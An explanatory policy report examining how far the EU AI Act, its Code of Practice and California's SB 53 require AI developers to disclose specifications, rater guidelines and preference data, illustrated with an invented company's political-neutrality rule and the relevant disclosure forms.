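# Whether AI transparency laws reach the training material that shapes a model's values

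## The training material that sets a model's values, and the laws in question

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train the model on an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it has no consistent way of responding when a person asks it something. The developer shapes its responses through further training, called post-training, which influences which requests the model refuses and whether it offers an opinion on abortion when a user wants one.

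Governments have started to make AI companies disclose how they build and test their models, most prominently through the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. How much either law makes them disclose about post-training depends on the wording of each duty and on what post-training consists of.

Developers shape a model's behaviour with three kinds of material, together called value-shaping training material in this report: specifications, rater guidelines and preference data. A specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, which some companies call a model spec and others a constitution. Rater guidelines are the developer's instructions to the people who label, rank or write answers for training. Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a human or an AI judged better.

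### From a written rule to a model's answer

Larkmoor, an invented company, sells access to a chatbot model in Europe and California. It has a 60-page specification, a 120-page rater guide and 500,000 recorded comparisons, and has published none of them. One rule in the specification is that the assistant does not volunteer its own view on contested political questions.

Real specifications cover the same subjects. Early in its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks how a model should reconcile a neutral political stance with helping users explore ideas freely. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists headings from an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are defaults at what OpenAI calls user level, so a user can override them, but only by asking explicitly.

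A rule that general is little help to a rater comparing two answers, so Larkmoor's staff devote four pages of the rater guide to it. They list the topics that count as contested, which include immigration levels, abortion and gun control but not the human cause of climate change. On contested topics, they tell raters to prefer an answer that takes no side over one that does, unless the user asked for the case for one side.

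Suppose Larkmoor has its model write two answers to the prompt "Should the government cut immigration by half?" Answer A supports the cut and gives decent reasons. Answer B lays out the main arguments for and against, notes where economists disagree about wages, and gives no verdict. Both are accurate and well written. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists clarity, relevance and accuracy as typical rating criteria. A rater using only those might well pick A because it answers the question, but a rater following the guide picks B.

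Larkmoor's records contain little information. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, formally represents a preference record in four parts: the prompt, the two answers and a mark for the one the rater chose. The record does not include the rater's reason. Someone who saw only this record could not tell whether B won because it was neutral or because it was shorter, although a few thousand records on political topics would show a pattern.

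The records then train a second model, the reward model, whose job is to predict what raters would choose. Its purpose is partly economic: as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers need far fewer human judgements once a model can supply the scores. The reward model gives every answer a number, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

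P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. The formula gives a 38% chance that a rater picks B. The rater did pick B, so training adjusts the reward model to raise B's score and lower A's. If the scores reach 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B after many similar records, the predicted chance rises to 77%.

In the last step, Larkmoor gives its chatbot model new prompts, has the reward model score the answers, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward signal. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the preference records directly. The updated model tends to lay out both sides on immigration. It may do the same on a political topic that no rater saw, because this kind of training carries over, to some degree, to cases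 outside the data.

If Larkmoor's staff had changed one line of the guide to tell raters to prefer the answer that takes a position and defends it, the same rater would have recorded A for the same two answers. The reward model would have learned to give high scores to answers that take a position, and the chatbot would have given users opinions on immigration. Users would have had no way of knowing which line of the guide caused this.

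### How much the guidelines decide

The best-documented real case is old for this field. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

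OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions themselves and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Some instructions ranked values. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They also told raters to reward epistemic humility, a readiness to admit uncertainty. The finished model hedged too much, sometimes listing several possible answers to a question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction to reward humility had partly caused this.

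They suspected this but did not test it, and wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on the data and the model needed more study. The example is still useful because nobody intended the result. No one at OpenAI had written a rule in favour of hedging on simple questions, and an outsider puzzled by the habit would have found the most likely explanation only in the guidelines.

The guidelines also do not determine every rating. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and because of cost, a single rater judged most comparisons. Where raters would disagree, the data reflect the judgement of whoever happened to be rating, and these raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. Disclosing one kind of material is therefore no substitute for disclosing another. Only the comparisons show which responses Larkmoor's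 raters actually preferred, while the guide explains what the company wanted from them.

A specification also does not reveal the guide beneath it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's specification "an interface, not an implementation". The specification describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but leaves out the training recipe and some of the company's internal policy distinctions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document, in part because training can teach unintended behaviour. Two companies could adopt Larkmoor's rule on contested questions word for word, list different questions as contested, and end up with noticeably different chatbots.

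### When the judge is a model

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now hand part of the judging to AI models. In AI feedback, a judge model receives the user's prompt, both answers and an instruction on how to choose, and its verdict replaces a human rater's in the record. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to label pairs of answers this way, and trained one reward model on those labels and another on human labels. For each task, it used the wording of the judge's prompt that had performed best.

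A developer can put passages of its specification into that prompt. Suppose Larkmoor does this for 100,000 of its 500,000 comparisons. The judge model receives the immigration question, two answers, A and B, and the rule that the assistant does not volunteer a view on contested political questions, and it returns B. The specification then enters training directly rather than through a rater guide, and the prompt serves the same purpose as four pages of the guide do for human raters. Both contain the same choice about neutrality, but a disclosure rule worded to cover "instructions to human labellers" would apply only to the guide.

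Larkmoor can also change the chatbot's behaviour without any training by editing its system prompt, the text a company gives a deployed model before the user's first message. A line added there can make the chatbot more opinionated until someone deletes it, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. System prompts are separate from training material, though some rules on AI disclosure address them together.

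### Why people ask for it, and four questions for any law

People outside the companies ask for this material because it contains choices the public disagrees about. OpenAI acknowledges that models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence does not remove the need to choose between values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted their model to the preferences of a particular group, chiefly their raters and themselves, and did not claim that this was the right group. Larkmoor's list of contested topics is a smaller example. Someone included immigration and left out climate change, and a citizen who agrees with both decisions might still want to know that someone made them.

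Suppose, then, that a legislature passes a disclosure law. How far it gets into Larkmoor's files depends on the answers to four questions.

- Which material does it cover? A duty to describe "training data" might take in the 500,000 comparisons and leave out the specification and the guide, which are documents about how to train.
- Who receives the information? It could be the public, a regulator bound to secrecy, or a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on Larkmoor's model. A journalist who wants to know why the chatbot will not discuss a topic gets nothing from a filing that only a regulator may open.
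- In what detail? Larkmoor might have to state that it used human feedback, or how many comparisons it collected, or what its raters were told to prefer. Only the last of these would reveal the rule on contested questions.
- With what force? A duty backed by a fine differs from a promise in a voluntary code, and both differ from a line that merely encourages publication.

The questions are independent, so a law can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might entitle a regulator to the full guide but give the public only a paragraph.

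### The two main laws in outline

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The chapter has two tiers of duties, and the lower tier applies to every provider of such a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model falls in the upper tier.

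The Act's upper tier is for systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also place a model there by decision. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for providers in this tier, including model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

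GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, according to Ouyang and colleagues, so the EU threshold is about thirty times that amount. The reinforcement-learning version of InstructGPT took less than 2% as much additional computation. That share has probably grown a good deal since 2022, but the comparison shows that a company can alter a model's values with a small fraction of the computation used to build it, so a threshold of this kind is only loosely related to the training that shapes those values.

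The Act is accompanied by a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the upper tier, and Meta is not listed. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission in some other way that they meet them.

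The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change that date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In its account of the change, the European Commission says it prefers to start with continued technical talks with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

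California's law is newer and covers fewer companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reported, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so post-training can help push a model over the threshold. Only developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heavier duties, which include publishing a frontier AI framework on how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

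Larkmoor used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model, released it in March 2026 without making the weights public, and took in $2 billion the year before. At that size, it owes the duties of both tiers in Europe and counts as a large frontier developer in California. It has also signed every chapter of the Code.

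## The EU's public summary of training content

Only one of the four duties in the AI Act's lower tier requires a company to publish anything about how it trained its model. Under that duty, in Article 53(1)(d), every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence must publish one too.

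Legislators explained their aims in recital 107, a paragraph in the law's preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. It refers broadly to data from both "pre-training and training", but the Summary it describes is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. On its own, the recital reads like a description of a copyright measure, because the only users of the Summary it mentions by name are copyright holders and its examples of what to list are large databases and data archives.

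The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, sets out the details in a notice with 34 numbered points and a form. Providers must use the form, which the Commission calls the "sole guidance" for these Summaries, so the voluntary Code of Practice adds nothing to this duty.

Under point 13 of the notice, the Summary covers data from every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning", whether or not anyone holds rights in the data. It therefore covers preference data. Point 13 excludes material that a model receives only while it operates, unless the model learns from it. Under that wording, Larkmoor can leave its system prompt out of the Summary.

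### Where preference data go on the form

The form has no separate category for preference data. Its second part groups data by where the provider got it, so preference comparisons that serve the same purpose in training can be listed in five different places.

Suppose Larkmoor's 500,000 comparisons came from four sources. Contracted raters made 300,000, an AI judge made 100,000, and users of Larkmoor's app made 60,000 by choosing between two answers. The company bought the other 40,000 from a data firm. It also downloaded a free public set of 200,000 more comparisons, which contains about 200 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

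| Comparisons | Section of the form | What Larkmoor must publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 from contracted raters | 2.6, other sources of data | A narrative description |
| 100,000 from an AI judge | 2.5, synthetic data | That it used such data, that they were text, and the judge model's name if that model is on the market (otherwise some information about it) |
| 60,000 from app users | 2.4, user data | That it trained on user interactions, that they were text, and a general description of the service |
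| 40,000 from a data firm | 2.2.2, private datasets from third parties | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 200,000 from a public set | 2.1, publicly available datasets | The name and a link if the set counts as large, otherwise a general description |

Most of Larkmoor's ratings fall under section 2.6, the least specific part of the form. The European Commission gives as examples "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and "human generated data through reinforcement learning", which closely match the work of Larkmoor's raters. Larkmoor ticks "yes" and describes the sources and the data in its own words. For datasets bought from third parties, the form lists the type of data, the nature of the content and the languages as things a description should indicate. Section 2.6 has no such list. A true narrative description could read "Contractors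 compared pairs of model answers in English and German".

The AI Office might not accept a sentence that short. The Act requires a summary that is "sufficiently detailed", and the notice calls on providers to report accurately, comprehensively and in good faith. An official could reasonably ask Larkmoor what subjects the answers dealt with, or whether the contractors also wrote answers themselves. It would be harder to justify asking for the instructions the contractors followed, because the box is about data and their sources.

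Section 1.3 could also lead providers to disclose a little about their raters. There, providers describe national, regional or demographic features of the training data if the information is readily available and relevant. The home countries and languages of InstructGPT's raters, for example, are arguably a feature of the data they produced. But the Commission does not mention raters in that section, so a company could reasonably defend leaving them out.

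Section 2.5 covers training a model directly on another model's outputs, and the European Commission gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. If Larkmoor's judge was a model that another company has on the market, Larkmoor has to name it and link to its Summary where one exists. The name is useful because the judge's own tendencies can carry over into its verdicts. A reader could look up the other company's specification, if there is one, to get some idea of what the judge would favour.

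If the judge was an unreleased model of Larkmoor's own, the company gives some information about it, including a general description of its training data, but only if known and as far as needed for people to exercise their rights or to stop providers from avoiding the other sections. In either case, Larkmoor does not have to reveal the prompt in which it told the judge to prefer neutral answers.

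The scope of section 2.5 is slightly unclear. It excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, for instance by generating descriptions of images, and a company might argue that an AI's verdict on two answers is also enrichment. That argument is weak because the Commission explicitly names AI feedback. It is harder to tell whether the section also covers human feedback. A reward model is an AI model, and its scores train the chatbot, so on a literal reading even the ratings by Larkmoor's contractors lead to training on another model's outputs. Section 2.6 includes human data from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the Commission didn't intend this reading.

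Larkmoor answers two yes-or-no questions about user data, one about interactions with its AI model and one about its other services. The form's examples of interactions are "user input and prompts". A user's choice between two answers is surely an interaction too, so the public can't tell from a "yes" which kind Larkmoor used. Training on what users type gives a model more text to imitate, while training on which answers they prefer uses them as raters, even though they have never seen the rater guide.

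Larkmoor might report comparisons it bought in any of three sections. Section 2.2.2 is the obvious one, but if the data firm had its staff label answers to Larkmoor's order, the result looks more like a commissioned dataset and belongs in section 2.6. If the firm owns the rights in the comparisons and licensed them commercially, section 2.2.1 applies, and Larkmoor would report only that it has such licences and that the data were text. The European Commission explains that it asks for so little there because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. This makes sense for a newspaper that has licensed its archive and already knows about the deal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how Larkmoor's chatbot learned to behave as it does. When a dataset fits several categories, the provider picks the most relevant one and reports it only there, so how much the public learns depends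 heavily on how Larkmoor classifies its purchases.

### The 3% rule for public datasets

Section 2.1 is for collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free of charge, such as a preference set that a university has put online. Here a provider may have to give an actual name and a link, which would let outsiders read the comparisons for themselves. But the duty to name applies only to "large" datasets. The European Commission counts a dataset as large if

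size of the dataset ÷ size of all public datasets of the same type used for training > 3%

with sizes taken after filtering and other pre-processing. "Type" here means text, images, audio or video. A provider may not split a dataset to get under the line.

Suppose Larkmoor trained on a total of 10 trillion tokens of public text. The threshold is then 300 billion tokens. The public preference set has 200 million, or 0.002% of the total, so it would have to be more than 1,500 times larger before Larkmoor had to name it. Larkmoor can include it in a general description of its remaining public datasets, which need not mention preferences. The set would exceed the threshold only if Larkmoor had used less than about 6.7 billion tokens of public text.

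The result changes completely when a Summary covers less data. Under point 28, a company that modifies someone else's model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified model reports only the data it used for the modification. Similarly, under point 30, if a provider's original model is already on the EU market, the Summary for a later version need only cover the data used to make the changes.

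If the changes used 2 billion tokens of public text, including the same preference set, the threshold would fall to 60 million tokens. The set would make up 10% of the total, so the company would have to name it and link to it. If the company used only part of the set, it would also have to indicate its general approach to selecting that part. For example, a company that dropped every comparison about politics would have to give the public at least a rough account of that choice.

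So whether anyone learns the name of the preference set can depend on the order in which Larkmoor releases its products. If Larkmoor had first sold the model in Europe without most of the post-training and released the chatbot six months later, the chatbot's own Summary could have been short and would have named the set. Because it released only the finished chatbot, it doesn't have to name the set, even though the training was the same. Companies may even be able to choose. Under point 30, later Summaries "only need to cover" the new data, so a provider seems free to report everything in one document and bring the threshold back up to 300 billion tokens. Point 28, which covers companies that modify someone else's model, is stricter and limits the report to the modification. A small firm that fine-tunes an existing model might therefore have to disclose more about its preference data than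 the large developer that built the model does about its own.

The Commission does not fix a unit for these sizes. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* raises this problem for scraped websites, where providers could count file size, tokens or something else. The unit will hardly matter for a small text dataset among trillions of tokens of other text.

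### What the Commission left out to protect trade secrets

A provider does not have to disclose the exact mix of its data sources (point 22). It reports only which of three size ranges each type of data falls into. For text, the ranges are below 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Larkmoor reports the top range. Its own 500,000 comparisons, perhaps 500 million tokens, make no visible difference to a total that large, and nobody outside the company learns that human raters made three times as many of the judgements as the AI judge.

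The Summary also doesn't have to cover most data selection. Section 3.2 asks providers for a general description of how they kept illegal material out of the training data, but the European Commission specifies that this does not extend to "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. If Larkmoor discarded the work of raters who kept preferring partisan answers, it could leave this out of the Summary. Under the general policy in point 18, providers can withhold commercially sensitive details of their sources and exactly how they curate data and train models.

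The Commission set the level of detail by weighing trade secrets against the interests of people who might use the Summary. It asks for specifics only where someone needs them to meaningfully exercise a right under EU law. Its notice lists copyright first among these rights, then data protection, and also discusses non-discrimination, cultural diversity, freedom of information and research, and fair competition. The form therefore requires the most detail about data in which an outsider may have a claim. For example, a website's owner can check whether the site is among the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. A narrative description is enough for a comparison made by a paid contractor, since probably no outsider would have a copyright claim in it.

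The form's approach is coherent as a way of serving rightsholders, but it works badly for preference data, which take up almost no space in the training set and have a large effect on how the model behaves. One of the Commission's own aims supports asking for more. In point 11 it hopes that Summaries will help academic institutions critically evaluate a model's "implications and limitations", and it cites the freedom of science. A political scientist studying neutrality in chatbots would want to know which subjects the raters judged and what they preferred, but the form requires neither. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) supports the duty but criticises "significant shortcomings in the template".

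The other version of Larkmoor, whose guide told raters to prefer answers that take a position, could have hired the same contractors, used the same judge model and collected the same number of comparisons in the same languages. Its Summary could then match the original company's word for word, even though its chatbot offers opinions on immigration and the original's declines to.

### Whether a specification or rater guide counts as "content used for training"

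The European Commission mentions neither specifications nor rater guidelines in the notice or the form. Whether they belong in a Summary is not fully settled, because the Act refers to "content", and a lawyer could reasonably argue that a rater guide is content used for training.

The lawyer would first argue that, in ordinary language, the guide is used for training. Larkmoor wrote it to train the model and uses it for nothing else, and the contractors would have made different choices without it. The argument is stronger with AI feedback, because a passage of the specification is part of the judge model's input. The lawyer would add that point 13 covers all types of data at all stages, and that the lack of a dedicated box proves little, since section 2.6 exists for whatever the other sections miss.

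Larkmoor's lawyers would reply that recital 107 explains "content" in terms of data, with databases and archives as examples, and that every box in part 2 of the form is for information about data and their sources. The guide affects the chatbot only through the raters' choices. If influence on training were enough, the company would also have to summarise its training code and the emails in which its researchers argued about the guide. The same reply applies to the AI judge's prompt, because the chatbot learns from the verdict and never receives the prompt. Point 18 also protects the way providers train their models, which a rater guide describes in detail. Finally, the Act requires providers to follow the template, so a company that has filled in every box properly can say it has complied.

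Larkmoor's side has the stronger argument, at least for the rater guide and for a specification that staff only consult. The judge's prompt is a less clear case, because a computer processes it to produce training data. Even there, developers use the form to report which model generated the data, but not what they told that model to do.

The answer is different if Larkmoor trains the chatbot on the specification itself. It could add the 60 pages, including the rule on contested political questions, to the documents that the model learns to predict. The specification would then be training data in the strictest sense, like a novel or a news article. Because Larkmoor wrote it, it belongs in section 2.6. Sixty pages come to about 40,000 tokens, a tiny share of the total, but section 2.6 has no 3% rule, so the document's size doesn't justify leaving it out.

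Even so, the public would learn very little about the specification's contents. The Commission states in point 16 that the form does not require details of the specific works a provider trained on, so Larkmoor could probably just write "internal documents describing how the model should behave." This would reveal that Larkmoor has a specification and trained on it, which is new information if the company has never acknowledged having one. But readers would not learn that the assistant withholds its views on immigration, or why climate change is not on the list of contested topics.

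Small changes in technique can change what the Summary discloses. Suppose Larkmoor has a model write 50,000 sample conversations that follow the specification, and trains the chatbot on those instead of on the 60 pages themselves. The conversations are synthetic data, so under section 2.5 Larkmoor names or describes the model that wrote them. The Summary omits the specification because it was only part of that model's instructions. If Larkmoor had instead put the specification on its website and its crawler had collected it in a general crawl of the web, section 2.3 would apply. The Summary would then list the website only if it was among the top 10% of domains by the amount scraped.

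### Deadlines, updates and possible changes

Larkmoor released its model in March 2026, so it had to publish its Summary the same day, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. They may leave out information that they cannot find despite their best efforts, or that would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they state and justify the gap. A company that kept poor records of who rated answers for a model in 2023 could use this exception. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed Summary and had not joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

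A provider that trains its model further on new data has to update the Summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change. WilmerHale points out that the Commission has not defined how much further training triggers an update. A more basic problem is that an update may not reveal a change in the rules used to collect preference data. If Larkmoor reverses its rule on political questions in June, collects 20,000 new comparisons under the new rule and retrains the chatbot, its old description of contractors comparing answers in English and German is still accurate, so the company might have nothing to change except the date.

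The Commission gave itself room to revise the form, possibly before its enforcement powers began, but there is no sign that it did. In late August 2026 the French version of the form's download page, the European Commission's *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still carried the date 24 July 2025. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act itself this year. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the regulation as a response to problems with implementation, such as missing technical standards. In the amended text that the European Commission has published, Article 53's sentence on the Summary is unchanged.

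A change may still come from copyright law. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a Commission consultation, open until 3 November 2026, on how copyright holders can enforce their rights against AI companies. Under one option, providers would give information to rightsholders confidentially, on request, "as an alternative" to publishing the top 10% of scraped domains. This would remove the most detailed part of the Summary from public view, though the Commission has stressed that the options do not indicate its preference. None of the options Slaughter and May list covers ratings, rater guidelines or specifications.

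## The EU's technical documentation for regulators

Regulators can learn more about a model's training than the public Summary contains. Under Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep the documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must also inform downstream providers, so that they have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and can meet their own duties under the Act.

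Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for regulators, and Annex XII does the same for the documentation given to downstream providers. Part of Annex XI applies only to systemic-risk models, and signatories of the Code of Practice handle that part under the Code's safety chapter. The European Commission can amend both annexes "in light of evolving technological developments". It could therefore add rater guidelines to Annex XI without asking legislators to amend the Act, provided it could point to a technical change that justified the addition.

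### The fields that touch on values

The Code's transparency chapter combines the two annexes into a single form, the *Model Documentation Form*. By the time a signatory releases a model, it must have recorded everything the form lists, though it can keep the information in another format. Tick boxes next to each field show who may receive the answer. Seven fields could reveal something about how Larkmoor shaped its chatbot's values.

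| Field | Recommended length | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design specifications of the training process | 400 words | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | Yes | No |
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | Yes | No |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | 200 words | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect identifiable biases | 200 words | Yes | No |
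| Data curation methodologies | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | 200 words | Yes | Yes |

There is no box for the public. The European Commission's published version of the Code encourages signatories to consider releasing some of the information, but they only have to put contact details for requests on their websites.

Regulators don't receive the answers automatically either, so Larkmoor could complete the whole form and never have to send them any of it. The AI Office has to request the answers, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, that another company built on the model.

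In the field on the training process, Larkmoor describes the stages of training, its techniques and key design choices, and what it designed the model to optimise for. The Code's drafters supplied a 78-word sample answer. Most of it describes how the model learns to predict text, but the last sentence mentions post-training on human preferences "to align the model with human values". The drafters didn't specify whose preferences or which values. A company that gave the same level of detail would tell the AI Office that it had used preference data, but not what its raters had preferred.

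Larkmoor could answer the question about optimisation by writing that reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to get the highest score from the reward model. That is also true of many competitors' chatbots, so an official would learn almost nothing from it about how Larkmoor's differs. Larkmoor could instead write that the score favours answers that are accurate, helpful and neutral on contested political questions. The wording of the field supports this fuller answer, because Larkmoor also has to set out its key design choices and assumptions.

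Under "decision rationale", Larkmoor explains how and why it made its key choices in training. The rule of political neutrality could well be one of them. In that case Larkmoor would also give its reason for the rule, perhaps that it didn't want to influence elections, which may not appear even in the rater guide. But the same 200 words also have to cover choices such as the training method and the mix of data, and Larkmoor decides which choices were key. It would almost certainly not mention its decision to leave climate change off the list of contested topics.

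The field on how data was obtained and selected comes closest to covering rater guidelines. In it, Larkmoor describes the "methods and resources used to annotate data", and annotation is a common term for what its raters do. The rater guide is arguably one of those resources, although "resources" could instead mean staff and software. Either way, Larkmoor could hardly describe its method properly without mentioning that its raters follow written instructions.

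### What remains of a 120-page guide

The guide comes to 60,000 words at 500 words a page. The field's recommended length is 300 words, which also have to cover web crawling, licensed text, purchased datasets, synthetic data and testing data. If Larkmoor gave a quarter of that space to its comparisons, it would have 75 words, or one for every 800 in the guide, which works out to two and a half words for the four pages on contested topics.

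A thorough entry could read: "Contractors in four countries made 300,000 comparisons between pairs of model answers, following written guidelines on accuracy, helpfulness, tone, safety and neutrality. Each contractor first passed a test, and supervisors rechecked one comparison in twenty. A language model made another 100,000 comparisons, following passages of our behavioural specification. App users made 60,000. We bought 40,000 from a data firm and downloaded a public set of 200,000."

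From those 66 words, an official would learn that Larkmoor has written guidelines and that a specification guided the AI judge. Larkmoor doesn't have to mention either in its Summary. The official would also learn that contractors made three times as many judgements as the AI judge, but only because Larkmoor volunteered the figures. The form's field for data size covers totals, and 700,000 comparisons would not be noticeable in a total of trillions of tokens.

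The entry reduces the four pages on contested topics to the word "neutrality". The official couldn't tell from it that the word refers to politics, let alone that immigration is on the list and the human cause of climate change is not. The other version of Larkmoor, which told its raters to prefer answers that take a position, might write "directness" instead. An attentive official could then spot a difference that wouldn't appear in the two Summaries. But both companies could leave out the criteria and write only "following written guidelines", which would make their entries match.

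The documentation covers data selection better than the Summary does. If Larkmoor discarded the work of partisan raters, that belongs under how the company selected its data, and probably also under measures against identifiable biases. Downstream providers might even learn of it, because they receive the field on data curation, which covers cleaning and filtering.

The word counts are only recommendations. Larkmoor could attach the guide, and the AI Office can ask for more if an answer has too little detail. Still, a company that has written 300 accurate words can reasonably claim that it did what the Code's drafters intended. The counts are less restrictive for a company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model. It documents only its own changes, so if those were all preference training, it could use all 300 words to describe them.

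Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. The transparency chapter does not require them to keep old versions of the rater guide itself. If Larkmoor rewrites its guide every few months and deletes the old versions, the 66 words may be the only record an official can find in 2029 of what raters were told in 2026.

### What Larkmoor's customers receive

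Downstream providers get their information without having to ask for it, but it contains little about values. On training data, the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists only the type, origin and curation methods. It omits what the provider designed the model to optimise for. The Code's form divides information the same way, so a customer sees Larkmoor's intended uses for the model but not its explanation of its design choices.

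Suppose a publisher builds a civics app for schools on Larkmoor's model. Pupils will ask it about immigration and abortion, so the publisher wants to know which subjects the model treats as contested. The annex sets only a minimum, and Article 53(1)(b) entitles the publisher to a good understanding of the model's limitations. If the model refuses to give a view on certain subjects, that is plausibly a limitation, at least for an app meant to discuss them.

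Signatories of the Code have also promised to answer further questions from downstream providers, normally within 14 days, when the answer is necessary for that understanding. Larkmoor can invoke trade secrets, but it could share the list of topics without the guide. If it refused, the publisher could complain to the AI Office, under Article 89(2) of the Act according to Mondaq. A customer with a specific question may therefore learn more about the rule on contested topics than an official who has only read the form.

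### Whether the Commission could demand the guide

The rater guide is not part of the documentation that Larkmoor has to draw up, so the European Commission would need a broader power to obtain it. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission may request that documentation "or any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". That wording is wide enough to include an internal document, but the Commission has to state the purpose of its request and specify the information it wants.

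The Commission might want the guide to check what Larkmoor wrote. If the company stated that its raters reward neutrality, the guide is the obvious evidence of whether they were told to. The Commission could justifiably say that it cannot judge whether the documentation is accurate without seeing the guide, or at least the relevant pages.

The other ground depends on the model's tier. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that companies with systemic-risk models, as Larkmoor has, must also assess and reduce risks that include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If Larkmoor's guide told raters to prefer the more persuasive answer, that instruction would clearly matter to an assessment of manipulation. For a smaller model, the Commission would have to rely on the need to check the documentation.

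The Act has no rule on which political questions a chatbot must treat as contested, so the Commission could not demand the four pages just to see whether it agreed with Larkmoor's list. Larkmoor could argue, probably correctly, that the request was not necessary for assessing compliance with the Act.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself, either because the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API (a programming interface for sending the model prompts) or by other technical means, "including source code". The law firm CMS read the draft rules for these evaluations as extending to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations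 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Experts with that kind of access could ask Larkmoor's model a thousand political questions and record which ones it declines to take a side on. If they ran it without the system prompt, they could also tell whether the behaviour came from training. They would still have to guess what the raters were told. The reward model would be more informative, because it learned its scores directly from the comparisons, but it is a separate model and Article 92 doesn't mention it.

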